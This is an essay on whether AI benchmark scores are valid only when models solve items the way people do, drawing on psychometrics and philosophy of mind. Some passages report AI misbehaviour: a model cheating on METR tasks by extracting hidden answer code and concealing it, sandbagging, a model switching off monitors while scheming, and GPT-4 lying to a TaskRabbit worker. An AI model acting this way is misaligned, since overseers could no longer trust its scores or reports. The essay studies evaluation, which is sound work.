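# Must an AI model solve benchmark items the way people do for the benchmark to be valid?

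## What makes a benchmark score valid, and why would the method of solving matter?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run a model on the tasks, report the share of right answers, and then usually treat that score as evidence of a broader ability. If a model solves 95% of a set of school word problems, for example, people infer that it can do arithmetic. That inference can be wrong. Models often reach right answers by methods no person would use, and researchers disagree about how this affects the inference. Some think a right answer reached this way is poor evidence of the skill, some think any method is acceptable as long as it keeps working, and some think only the answers matter.

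Psychologists and educational researchers have argued about the same inference in human testing since at least the 1950s, and benchmark researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. A *construct* is the skill or attribute that a tester wants to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of that construct. On most accounts, validity belongs to an interpretation of the score, not to the test. For example, a mathematics test may be a sound way to place pupils in next year's course but a bad way to judge their teacher.

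The *target domain* is the full range of cases that a tester wants the score to be informative about, and it is nearly always wider than the test. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, an article on school examinations, extends it beyond other questions an examiner might have set to include tasks in later study and in jobs. *Competence* is the underlying ability and *performance* is the behaviour on a particular occasion, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky made standard in the 1960s. Performance may fall below competence when a pupil who knows how to add is tired, and it will exceed competence when a pupil has seen the answer sheet.

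### Four ways to score 100% on an addition test

Take a test of 200 sums, each of which adds two three-digit numbers, and four solvers who all score 100%.

The *memoriser* has seen the test before and has stored its 200 answers. The *school adder* writes the numbers in columns, works from right to left and carries the one, as children learn to do. The *rule-of-thumb solver* also works in columns, but to decide whether a column receives a carried one, it checks the two columns to the right and no further. With three-digit numbers there are never more than two columns to check, so the rule never goes wrong. With longer numbers it sometimes does: given 4,445 + 5,555 it answers 9,000, because the carry that should reach the thousands starts three columns away. (By simple arithmetic this spoils about one random four-digit sum in 220, and about one fifty-digit sum in five.)

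The *remainder solver* adds numbers by a method that no school teaches. It divides each number by 2, 7, 11 and 13, adds the remainders for each divisor, and works back to the total that fits them. Two three-digit numbers add up to at most 1,998, which is less than 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 2,002, so only one possible total fits. For longer numbers, the solver uses more primes, so the method works at any length.

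The score of 100% doesn't distinguish these four solvers. A new set of three-digit sums would expose the memoriser, and enough long sums would expose the rule-of-thumb solver. But right answers alone can't distinguish the school adder from the remainder solver, because both are always right.

| Solver | New three-digit sums | Longer sums | Do people work this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoriser | fails | fails | Yes, pupils learn answers by heart |
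| School adder | right | right | Yes |
| Rule-of-thumb solver | right | sometimes wrong | Yes, or in much the same way |
| Remainder solver | right | right | No |

The last two columns of the table classify the solvers differently. If "human-like" means only "the sort of thing people do", then the memoriser qualifies and the remainder solver does not, which is odd if the aim is to find out who can add. So anyone who asks for human-like solving should mean the process used by people who have mastered the skill. If the solvers are sorted by generality instead, the school adder and the remainder solver qualify and the other two do not.

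Whether a method is general also depends on the target domain. A *shortcut* gives right answers on the test items but fails elsewhere in the target domain, while a *general algorithm* gives right answers across the whole domain, whether or not people use that algorithm. The rule-of-thumb solver has a general algorithm for a shop that only adds pairs of prices between £1.00 and £9.99, but a shortcut for a bank.

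### What theories of validity ask about process

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the older kinds of validity into a single question about what a score means, and listed six aspects of the evidence that bears on it. For the "substantive" aspect, a tester needs a theory of the processes that a task calls for and evidence that test-takers engage in them. Messick called the memoriser's advantage "construct-irrelevant easiness". His examples are a reading passage that some pupils already know well and a sight-reading piece that a musician has already practised. Yet he held that validity requires no single form of evidence, including evidence about process, and that a tester who cannot obtain one kind may rely more on the others if the whole argument is compelling.

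Much the same position appears in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, guidance published jointly by three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME). The 2014 edition lists five sources of evidence for validity. One is *response-process evidence*, which is evidence about how test-takers arrive at their answers. The others are the test's content, its internal structure, its relations to other variables and the consequences of using it. How much process matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that a test measures mathematical reasoning, someone has to check that test-takers reason about the material and do not just apply a standard algorithm that fits only those items. If several methods lead to the solution and the tester cares only whether people reach it, the argument for validity does not need evidence about process. For example, carrying the one is good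 evidence that a student can add but rather poor evidence of mathematical reasoning, because the routine is designed to work without it.

With people, testers collect such evidence by asking them to think aloud, or by recording eye movements and response times. NAGB, the board that sets policy for the national school assessment in the United States, says that a test of higher-order thinking needs a demonstration that people are not simply recalling something, which is what the memoriser does. Zumbo, Maddox and Care report that assessment researchers do not agree even on what response-process data are, so the field is less settled than the official guidance might suggest.

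A second account starts from the claim the tester wants to make. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks the tester to write out the argument that leads from the answers to that claim, state every assumption, and then judge how plausible each step is. For the addition test, the tester might argue from 200 right answers that the solver can do three-digit sums in general, then that it can do sums of any length, and finally that "this solver can add". Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this to machine learning and write it as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that the measurement and some further assumptions together imply the inference. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the researcher has to narrow the conclusion.

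Their treatment of the first step is statistical, and it shows exactly where the addition test misleads. Let $\ell$ be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The error of solver $f$ on a test of $n$ items is the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

while the quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$ over the whole distribution from which the items come. The first is a good estimate of the second if the items are independent of the solver, if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. (Two hundred right answers out of 200 rule out an error rate above about 1.5%, at the usual 95% level.) The memoriser breaks the condition of independence, because it had the test in advance. The rule-of-thumb solver breaks no condition at all. Its expected error on three-digit sums really is zero,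 and the statistics are in perfect order. The argument goes wrong only at the next step, where someone moves to longer sums that the distribution never contained, and there a larger sample of three-digit sums is no help.

The third account is the most demanding about process. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validation research should therefore study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. Shepard (2016) doubts that the simplicity of their definition makes it better, but takes their main argument to be a call to replace correlations that lack a theory with a strong theory of how examinees respond. On this account, the memoriser's score measures nothing about addition, because no ability to add helped produce it.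 The remainder solver is harder to classify, because something in it reliably causes the right answers, but whether that is "the ability to add" depends on one's theory of that ability.

Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal account and the argument-based account as compatible, because the first is about what validity is and the second is about how we could know that a test has it. That seems right. The accounts give reasons to care how test-takers reach their answers, but as stated, they don't require test-takers to reach them the way a person would. They were developed for tests of people, so there was little reason to consider such a requirement.

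### How benchmark authors handle the question

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found that 53.4% of the articles gave some evidence for construct validity. The standard for evidence was low. For instance, using real-world tasks so that the problems reflected actual coding was enough. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only 16.0% of articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat rough because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

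Bean and colleagues write that for many phenomena, how a model reaches an answer is "equally as important" as whether the answer is correct. They write this in a passage about contamination, the leaking of test items into training data, which is the memoriser's case. The kinds of validity they name as the basis of their questionnaire do not include response processes, so their review cannot show how many benchmark authors looked at process. It does contain a real example similar to the rule-of-thumb solver. The AIME, an American mathematics competition that benchmark authors like to reuse, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems would not predict its performance with larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models struggle with.

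Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, are more critical, saying that few benchmarks, if any, have been through construct validation. The two papers do not really conflict, because offering some evidence is much weaker than validating a test. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measure different things, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. One benchmark for social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. The tests may still be sound, since models that are good at one thing may tend to be good at the rest. But comparing scores with other scores will often fail to show what a benchmark measures, which makes evidence about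 process more attractive.

### Human-like at which level?

Anyone who requires a human-like process has to say in what respect it should resemble a person's. The usual way to do this comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in his 1982 book *Vision* distinguished three levels at which any information-processing system can be described. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register, so addition is a fitting example.

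The top level, the *computational* level, describes what the system computes and why. The school adder and the remainder solver are identical at this level, since both compute the sum of any two whole numbers. The rule-of-thumb solver computes a different function, which matches addition up to three digits and then starts to differ from it. The middle level, *representation and algorithm*, covers how the system encodes the numbers and what steps it takes. The school adder uses columns of digits and carries a one, while the remainder solver uses four remainders and no columns. The bottom level is the *hardware*, where a child with a pencil differs from a chip even if both carry the one. Requiring similarity at this level would disqualify every computer program, regardless of how it performed on the test.

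Arguments about human-like solving are mostly about the middle level, where the demand can be loose or strict. A loose version requires the solver to use the same concepts as people, such as place value, while a strict version requires the same steps in the same order. If two solvers with equal scores make some errors, those errors may show that their methods differ, even to someone who can't inspect how they work. A child who forgets to carry when adding 347 and 285 will answer 522 instead of 632. A remainder solver that gets the remainder for 13 wrong will be off by some multiple of 154, which is not a typical mistake for a child.

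The dispute about benchmarks comes down to three positions:

- *A human-like process is required.* A score shows that a model has a skill only if the model reaches its answers, at some stated level, in the way that people with the skill do.
- *Any general algorithm will do.* A score shows the skill if the method behind it gives right answers across the target domain, however strange the method may look to a person.
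- *Results alone suffice.* A score shows the skill if the test samples the target domain well, and nobody needs to know anything about the method.

If the target domain is whole numbers of any length, only the school adder meets the demand for a human-like process at the level of the algorithm. Someone who accepts any general algorithm would also accept the remainder solver, but would want some evidence about its method, perhaps like the evidence researchers got when they examined the insides of small neural networks and found unfamiliar ways of adding. Someone who looks only at results would accept any solver that keeps answering correctly on a fair sample. New sums would expose the memoriser immediately, but the rule-of-thumb solver could go undetected for much longer, because it has roughly a 64% chance of a perfect score on 100 random four-digit sums.

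## Is a skill defined by the result or by the way it is reached?

Most people would agree that the remainder solver can add, even though its method is odd. But it can't do column addition, because it never writes a column, and getting more sums right would not change that. Adding, in this everyday sense, is an *outcome-defined construct*, meaning a skill defined only by the results a solver achieves over a stated range of cases. Column addition is a *process-defined construct*, because its definition includes how the solver reaches the answer.

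It is often unclear whether a word refers to a skill defined by its outcome or by the process behind it, but a thought experiment helps. Suppose that a solver has answered every question correctly and is guaranteed to keep doing so. The skill is process-defined if any discovery about how the solver produces its answers could make people take back the claim that it has the skill, and outcome-defined otherwise.

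The guarantee is unrealistic, but the experiment doesn't work without it. Without it, people who learn that the memoriser had the answer sheet will stop saying that it can add mainly because they expect it to fail on new sums, which is a worry about results. Information about method is useful evidence whether a construct is defined by result or by process. If it is defined by process, the method is also part of what the claim means.

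### Chess, translation, arithmetic, planning and deception

Chess strength is about as outcome-defined as a skill can be. Chess federations rate players with a system named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A player with rating $R_A$ who meets a player with rating $R_B$ has an expected score of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who is 200 points stronger should therefore score about 0.76 per game. After the game, the rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. How the player chose the moves doesn't enter the calculation, so a grandmaster who turned out to choose them by some absurd ritual would keep the rating. (A grandmaster who turned out to have a phone in the toilet would not, but that is because the results belong to the program on the phone.)

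Translation can also be judged by its result. A hospital that needs a discharge letter in Polish wants the patient to understand what the doctor meant. If the letter does that, it is a good translation, even if software produced it from statistical patterns in millions of sentences. Some people would still deny that the software understands Polish. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes such an argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who hold that a system trained only on text cannot connect words to the things they refer to. They may be right about understanding, but the letter can still be a good translation.

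Mental arithmetic is different because the name specifies part of the method. A child who multiplies 47 by 38 on a hidden calculator gets the right answer but has not done mental arithmetic. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a program that "learns" multiplication by storing products in a table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, it adds the correct answer. They also imagine a world in which only a small set of numbers matters, so that the table could eventually cover every problem and would then be a general algorithm. If only three-digit numbers mattered, 810,000 entries would be enough. Hu and colleagues still deny that the program has learned to multiply in a human-like way. They concede that people use lookup tables too, and most adults do remember that 7 × 8 is 56. So a tester who wants to measure mental calculation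 has to specify how much of the answer the solver must work out rather than recall.

"Planning" can be defined by the result or by the way it is reached. A delivery company that buys a route planner wants short routes and doesn't mind if they come from a stored list. A psychologist who says that a child plans means that the child considers later steps before taking the first one. In noughts and crosses, a player can avoid ever losing by using a table that lists a few thousand positions and the best reply to each. This player plays perfectly without looking ahead, and so plans by the company's standard but not by the psychologist's. A perfect record also doesn't show whether a system is intelligent under François Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

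Deception, in the ordinary sense, depends on intention. Suppose a clerk tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 11:40, when it leaves at 11:10. This is a mistake if the clerk misread the timetable and a lie if the clerk wanted the traveller to miss the train, though the words and the result are the same. Researchers can choose a weaker definition. *AI Deception*, a 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues, defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, partly to avoid having to settle whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions. This makes deception easier to test for, but a system that meets the definition has not necessarily lied in the ordinary sense.

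### The dispute over theory of mind

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people. The classic test for children is the Sally-Anne task. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, Anne moves it under the couch, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "on the table" has understood that Sally's belief is false.

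The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written tasks of this sort and reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do. Other researchers changed small details of such tasks and found that models failed the altered versions. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the dilemma Kosinski drew from his results: either the tests are valid and the models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists have to re-examine their tests and perhaps drop them.

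Hu and colleagues think much of this disagreement comes from asking two different questions. A person observes actions $A$ and infers the mental states $M$ behind them through some mental computation $f$. A model given the same actions infers $M'$ through $f'$. The first question is whether $M = M'$, so that the model matches people's behaviour, and the second is whether $f = f'$, so that it matches the computation behind that behaviour. "The model has theory of mind" can mean yes to either question. It can also make the stronger claim that the shared computation is literally theory-like, in that it uses a model of how mental states cause actions to work backwards from actions to mental states. Hu and colleagues observe that most of the favourable studies answer the first question and most of the unfavourable ones aim at the second, so both sets of findings could be correct.

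Their reply to the dilemma uses another psychological test, in which researchers put a red dot on an animal's or a child's forehead and see whether it touches its own forehead in front of a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children. Children who pass presumably do not use the engineer's rule.

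The example is persuasive, but it doesn't clearly favour the second question over the first. The robot would fail with a blue dot, so even someone who cares only about results has enough reason to reject it. The same is true of much of the evidence against the models. In one of Kosinski's tasks, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Models correctly predicted that she would believe the label. When researchers made the bag transparent, the models gave the same prediction, which was now wrong. Hu and colleagues rightly treat failures like this as evidence about computation, but they are also wrong answers. The two questions have different answers only if a model gets the altered cases right too but works differently from a person.

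Even the wrong answers are hard to interpret. A solver might fail the transparent-bag task because it doesn't apply what it knows about transparency, or because the longer story is harder to follow. In a later experiment, people also did worse on altered tasks of this kind, though not as badly as the models.

Hu and colleagues prefer to define theory of mind by the computation, mostly for a practical reason. Theory of mind covers so many behaviours that nobody could list them all, just as nobody would test multiplication by checking every product. They recommend benchmarks built around the suspected computation. In one of these, AGENT, a model learns from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge over a pit, and then has to judge scenes in which the shortest way leads through a hole in a barrier. This seems a better test than more Sally-Anne stories. But it still scores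 answers, so someone who defines theory of mind by its results could use it unchanged.

Requiring $f = f'$ is also difficult because psychologists disagree about $f$, the computation people use. People may reason from a theory of behaviour, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or go directly from visible cues to mental states. Until psychologists settle this, a benchmark author can require a human-like computation only in fairly general terms.

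Defining a skill by its results also requires specifying which results count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates the ability to predict what someone believes from the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that prediction. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models tracked the beliefs of characters in a story but struggled to work out what to do in response. It is unclear whether those models "have theory of mind", even if we consider only their results.

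### Two kinds of evidence about a score

In 1983, the psychologist Susan Embretson introduced two terms for discussing this problem, *construct representation* and *nomothetic span*. In *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, Yang and Embretson define construct representation as the processing components, strategies and stored knowledge that people apply when they solve an item. Testers study it by changing features of the items and observing how performance changes, or by building mathematical models of the solving process. Nomothetic span is how scores relate to other measures, such as school grades or results on similar tests, and testers study it by correlating the scores with those measures.

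Loe, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined both for a number-series test in *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models*. They wrote a program that generates items from five hypothesised mental operations. Solving the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 requires finding how each number follows from the last, while 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8 also requires noticing that two series alternate. All five operations helped predict how hard the items were, which supports the theory of how people solve them. Scores also correlated moderately to highly with a separate ability test, so the nomothetic span was adequate.

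A test can have one of the two kinds of evidence without the other. Yang and Embretson give the example of a quantitative reasoning test that people answer mainly by studying the wrong options. Such a test might still predict school grades quite well, if clever pupils are good at this, but it would not measure the reasoning it was meant to measure.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for something similar in MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Using answers from 1,000 models, they estimated that ability on the science and mathematics questions correlated at 0.965 with ability on the rest, which suggests that the two groups measure nearly the same thing. They also tested whether nine features of a question's wording predicted its difficulty. A high density of names made science and mathematics questions harder but had no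 noticeable effect on the others, which suggests that the two groups make different demands. Paquin and Jain conclude that the overall score measures factual recall more than reasoning. That conclusion is rather strong for these results, because only one of the nine features had a reliably different effect in the two groups under their strictest checks, and all nine together explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the benchmark.

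For some constructs, a correct answer can count against the model. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, studied language models that researchers use to stand in for particular survey respondents. Across 17 tasks, the models matched people's answers with an accuracy of 67.8% to 72.0%, but the correlations on individual items were mostly below 0.30. One task asked for the number of African countries after showing an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's guesses towards it. Three of the models gave the correct figure, 54, in 93% to nearly 100% of cases. Those answers would score well in a geography quiz, but a stand-in for a person is supposed to make the person's mistakes. Zhang and Ma therefore require similar processes as well as similar correlations.

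A fair sample of the target domain and sensible correlations with other measures may be enough to validate a benchmark if the construct is defined by the outcome, but not if it is defined by the process, because a solver using the wrong process could still score well on that sample and show those correlations. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore make specifying the construct part of the first step of validation, before collecting evidence. Theory of mind shows the problems with leaving this until later.

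### Essays graded by computer

Educational testers had a version of this argument decades before language models. In *The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer* (1966), the psychologist Ellis Page described a program that graded school essays. The program couldn't judge qualities such as fluency or diction directly, so Page used measurable proxies, which he called "proxes", including the length of the essay, the average length of its words, and the number of commas. He weighted these to best predict the grades of human judges. The program agreed with the judges about as well as they agreed with one another. Page printed a table of correlations among five graders and challenged readers to find the computer.

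Page knew that his program did not read. He distinguished simulating ratings, which only requires matching the human grades, from analyzing the writing itself more deeply. If "grading essays" means producing the grades that experienced teachers would give, his program was fairly good at it, at least on essays that pupils wrote in the ordinary way.

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates an essay of grammatical nonsense. One essay, on privacy, began, "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." A commercial grading program gave it 5.4 out of 6. Perelman later reported that BABEL's essays also scored well with e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service uses in large exams such as the GRE.

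One reply from the test makers was that a human also grades each essay in examinations like the GRE, and a second human grades it if the first and the program disagree. This is a good defence of the examination, but it implies that the program should not grade alone. ETS researchers had recommended the same in 2001, after they invited experts to try to fool e-rater and many got undeserved high scores. In 2018 another ETS group published a filter to detect BABEL's essays, which may not detect those of later generators. An ETS scientist also replied that a student who can attend to everything the program measures is writing well. That may be true of most students, but BABEL satisfied the measures with incoherent essays.

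The graders gave high marks to BABEL's worthless essays, which is a bad outcome, so their failure is consistent with defining the skill by its outcome. BABEL changed the target domain from essays that pupils write honestly to all the texts that someone might submit to get a high score. Length and vocabulary go together with quality in honest essays but need not in the wider set, so high agreement with human raters on honest essays was little evidence of accuracy on the wider set. Anyone who knew that the grading program relied on such proxies could have predicted the problem without running BABEL, which is a reason to study the process even if one cares only about results.

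### Which routes to a result count?

If a skill is defined by its result, the definition also needs rules about how a solver may reach that result. *Back to Basics*, a 2018 paper by Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, describes programs that learn Atari games by a kind of artificial evolution, in which random variations of a neural network compete for the highest score. In one of the games, Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. One evolved agent finished the first level and then began hopping, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the cubes started to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The researchers did not know why, but the agent had evidently found a bug. It couldn't exploit the bug reliably, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test runs.

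Whether the agent was good at Q*bert depends on what one wanted to know. The researchers had asked it to score points, and its best runs did that extremely well. But those runs showed almost nothing about whether it could clear the pyramid level after level. People who compete to finish video games quickly have the same problem, and they often rank runs with glitches separately from runs without them. Designers of game-playing programs have sometimes added other limits, such as how fast the program may act.

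In June 2026 the same problem made an important measurement almost unusable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended enormously on how METR scored such attempts:

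| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these values a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and each has a flaw. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits the model with software that it may never have written. Discarding the attempts left METR without any data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for an estimate this high. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

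The time horizon can include a rule against cheating without defining skill by the way a result is reached, since METR will count a program written in a way no human programmer would think of. Results alone can justify the rule, because a customer who orders software wants it to work, and stealing the answers to a hidden test does not make it work. In a test of hacking ability, however, extracting hidden code might be the skill that the tester wants to measure. So people who look only at results still have to decide which methods to allow, and they can't make that decision from the score.

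### Dangerous capabilities and scheming

Tests of dangerous capability can define the skill by its result because the harm does not depend on the method. A model that breaks into a hospital's computers harms the hospital whether it reasons like a human hacker or in a way nobody understands. These tests also rule out fewer methods, because real attackers do not follow rules. But a failed break-in is weaker evidence than a successful one. Rushing mentions the worry that a model might recognise a test and deliberately conceal what it can do. A tester who concludes from a low score that a capability is absent therefore has to assume that the model was trying, which is an assumption about process.

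Scheming, by contrast, is defined partly by a model's goal and its intention to hide that goal. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, describes it as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system that hides its true capabilities and objectives. Suppose that two models switch off a monitoring program, one to pursue a goal that its developers would forbid and the other because it misreads an instruction to close unnecessary programs. The logs might show the same commands, but only the first model has schemed. A count of monitors switched off therefore cannot define scheming, though it may well be part of the evidence.

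An early test of GPT-4 shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of claim. Before OpenAI released the model in 2023, the team that later became METR tested whether it could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block computer programs. The model told the worker that it had a visual impairment, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 could deceive autonomously. Rushing reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that the testers had to prompt and guide the model a great deal, and that it's unclear whether GPT-4 has the kind of internal states that lying requires. Even if she is right on both points, the test still shows that someone could use GPT-4, with help, to get past a CAPTCHA.

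Some critics go further and hold that behaviour is no evidence of a mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it, such as a connection between its words and the world. Rushing translates this rule into probabilities and finds that it has the absurd consequence that failing a behavioural test counts as evidence that a system has the theoretical feature. People believe in such features partly because they help to produce successful behaviour, so failure should count against them. He recommends that researchers use the observed behaviour to revise their causal theories of these systems. That seems reasonable for scheming as well. If a model switches off the monitor only when this serves the suspected goal, and stops when the goal is removed, a simple misreading becomes a poor explanation. Embretson recommended the same strategy for test items, where the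 experimenter changes a feature and watches how the response changes.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it somewhat reassuring that these tendencies were so easy to detect. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer of them, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

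## Can the same ability come from different mechanisms?

Whether a skill is defined by its result or its process matters only if different mechanisms can produce the same result. They clearly can for addition, but this is harder to establish for seeing, feeling pain or holding a conversation. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about *multiple realizability*, the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same ability or mental state.

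### Octopuses, coins and corkscrews

Hilary Putnam made the thesis famous in 1967, in a paper against the theory that each mental state is identical to a particular physical state of the brain. If pain is one such state, every creature that feels pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, must be able to have that same state. Putnam admitted that evolution might have produced the same state more than once, as it produced similar eyes in octopuses and mammals, but he thought this was an ambitious assumption. He proposed that pain is a *functional* state, defined by its role. Injury causes it, it interacts with the creature's other states, and it makes the creature try to get away.

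Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added more evidence in 1972. They argued that brains sometimes recover an ability after damage by using a different area, that unrelated species may behave alike despite different physiology, and that it seems at least possible to build a machine that shares some of our mental states. Two years later Fodor gave an example from economics. The law that bad money drives out good can't be restated in the language of physics, because coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common.

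People sometimes use these arguments to support more than they establish. Putnam's octopus differs from a person in its tissue, but its internal states are supposed to be related to one another in much the same way as a person's. (Block and Fodor thought this required too much sameness, since two creatures might share a pain without sharing their whole organisation.) In terms of Marr's levels, the difference is in the hardware. Someone who insists that a model must use a human-like algorithm can accept all of this, because nobody in the dispute over benchmarks objects to a model running on silicon. Defending the remainder solver requires the stronger claim that different *algorithms* can produce the same ability.

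William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that even the weaker claim gets much of its appeal from philosophers describing mental states in less detail than brain states. Philosophers call both an octopus and a person looking for food "hungry", but describe the brain state so finely that hardly any two animals could share it. If they used the same level of detail for both, the contrast would shrink. Bechtel and Mundale also noted that neuroscientists routinely compare brain areas across species and learn about human vision from monkeys, which would be strange if the mechanisms had little in common.

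Lawrence Shapiro asked in 2000 what makes two mechanisms different. Two corkscrews of the same design work the same way even if one is steel and the other aluminium, but a waiter's corkscrew, with a single lever, works differently from a winged corkscrew, with two arms. When the mechanisms do differ, Shapiro argued, there may be little to say about corkscrews as a class except that they remove corks.

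In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Shapiro turned this into a test. Two systems count as a case of multiple realization only if they have the same ability, their mechanisms differ, and the difference affects how they produce the ability and is more than ordinary variation between individuals. Some famous examples do badly on this test. Mriganka Sur and colleagues, for instance, rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could see with it. The rewired area developed an arrangement of cells much like the one in normal visual cortex, so the mechanism was to that extent the same. The arrangement was less orderly than usual, but the ferrets also saw less sharply, so they didn't have quite the same ability.

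Addition passes the test because the school adder and the remainder solver get the same sums in different ways, one by carrying digits and the other by combining remainders. A critic could still ask whether "adding" is too coarse a description. To tell which of two long numbers is larger, the school adder can compare digits from the left, but a solver that stores them as remainders first has to reconstruct the numbers. So if "can do arithmetic" means having a whole group of related abilities at ordinary speed, the two solvers may not share that ability. The objection is stronger for words like "reasoning". Someone who claims that a model reasons, but in its own way, may be using a description so coarse that it covers two different abilities.

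### Same answers or same algorithm?

Zenon Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition* provides useful terms for the stronger claim. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same algorithm. The school adder and the remainder solver are only weakly equivalent.

We can compare algorithms only after agreeing on which operations are basic. A child who remembers that 7 + 8 is 15 and a child who counts it out on her fingers may both work in columns and carry the one, but the first child adds 7 and 8 in one step and the second takes eight. Pylyshyn therefore thought that strong equivalence required the same basic operations, and that researchers could look for it in how long a system takes. The school adder needs extra steps for 347 + 285, which has two carries, but not for 342 + 215, which has none.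 The remainder solver takes the same steps for both. If a model slowed down on exactly the sums that slow people down, that would be some evidence that they share an algorithm, though different algorithms can have similar timings.

Requiring a model to use the same algorithm as people who have the skill means requiring strong equivalence. A looser version requires only the same concepts, which is more than correct answers but less than strong equivalence. The other two positions don't require strong equivalence. One accepts any general algorithm, as long as the model's answers are correct across the target domain and its method gives some reason to expect this. The other relies on results alone, so it needs evidence from a fair sample that the answers are correct across the domain.

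This is weak equivalence to a perfect solver, which is easy to confuse with weak equivalence to people. People doing sums forget to carry digits and misread their own handwriting, so a model that never makes a mistake is not even weakly equivalent to them. For most benchmarks this difference doesn't matter, because a customer who wants correct sums doesn't need the model to make human mistakes. It does matter for the stand-ins for survey respondents that Zhang and Ma studied, because a correct answer could misrepresent what a person would have said.

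### Block's lookup machine

Can a system give the right output for every input and still lack the ability? In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing machines by conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block improves this test before attacking it. Because a judge may be gullible or prejudiced, Block removes the judge and considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

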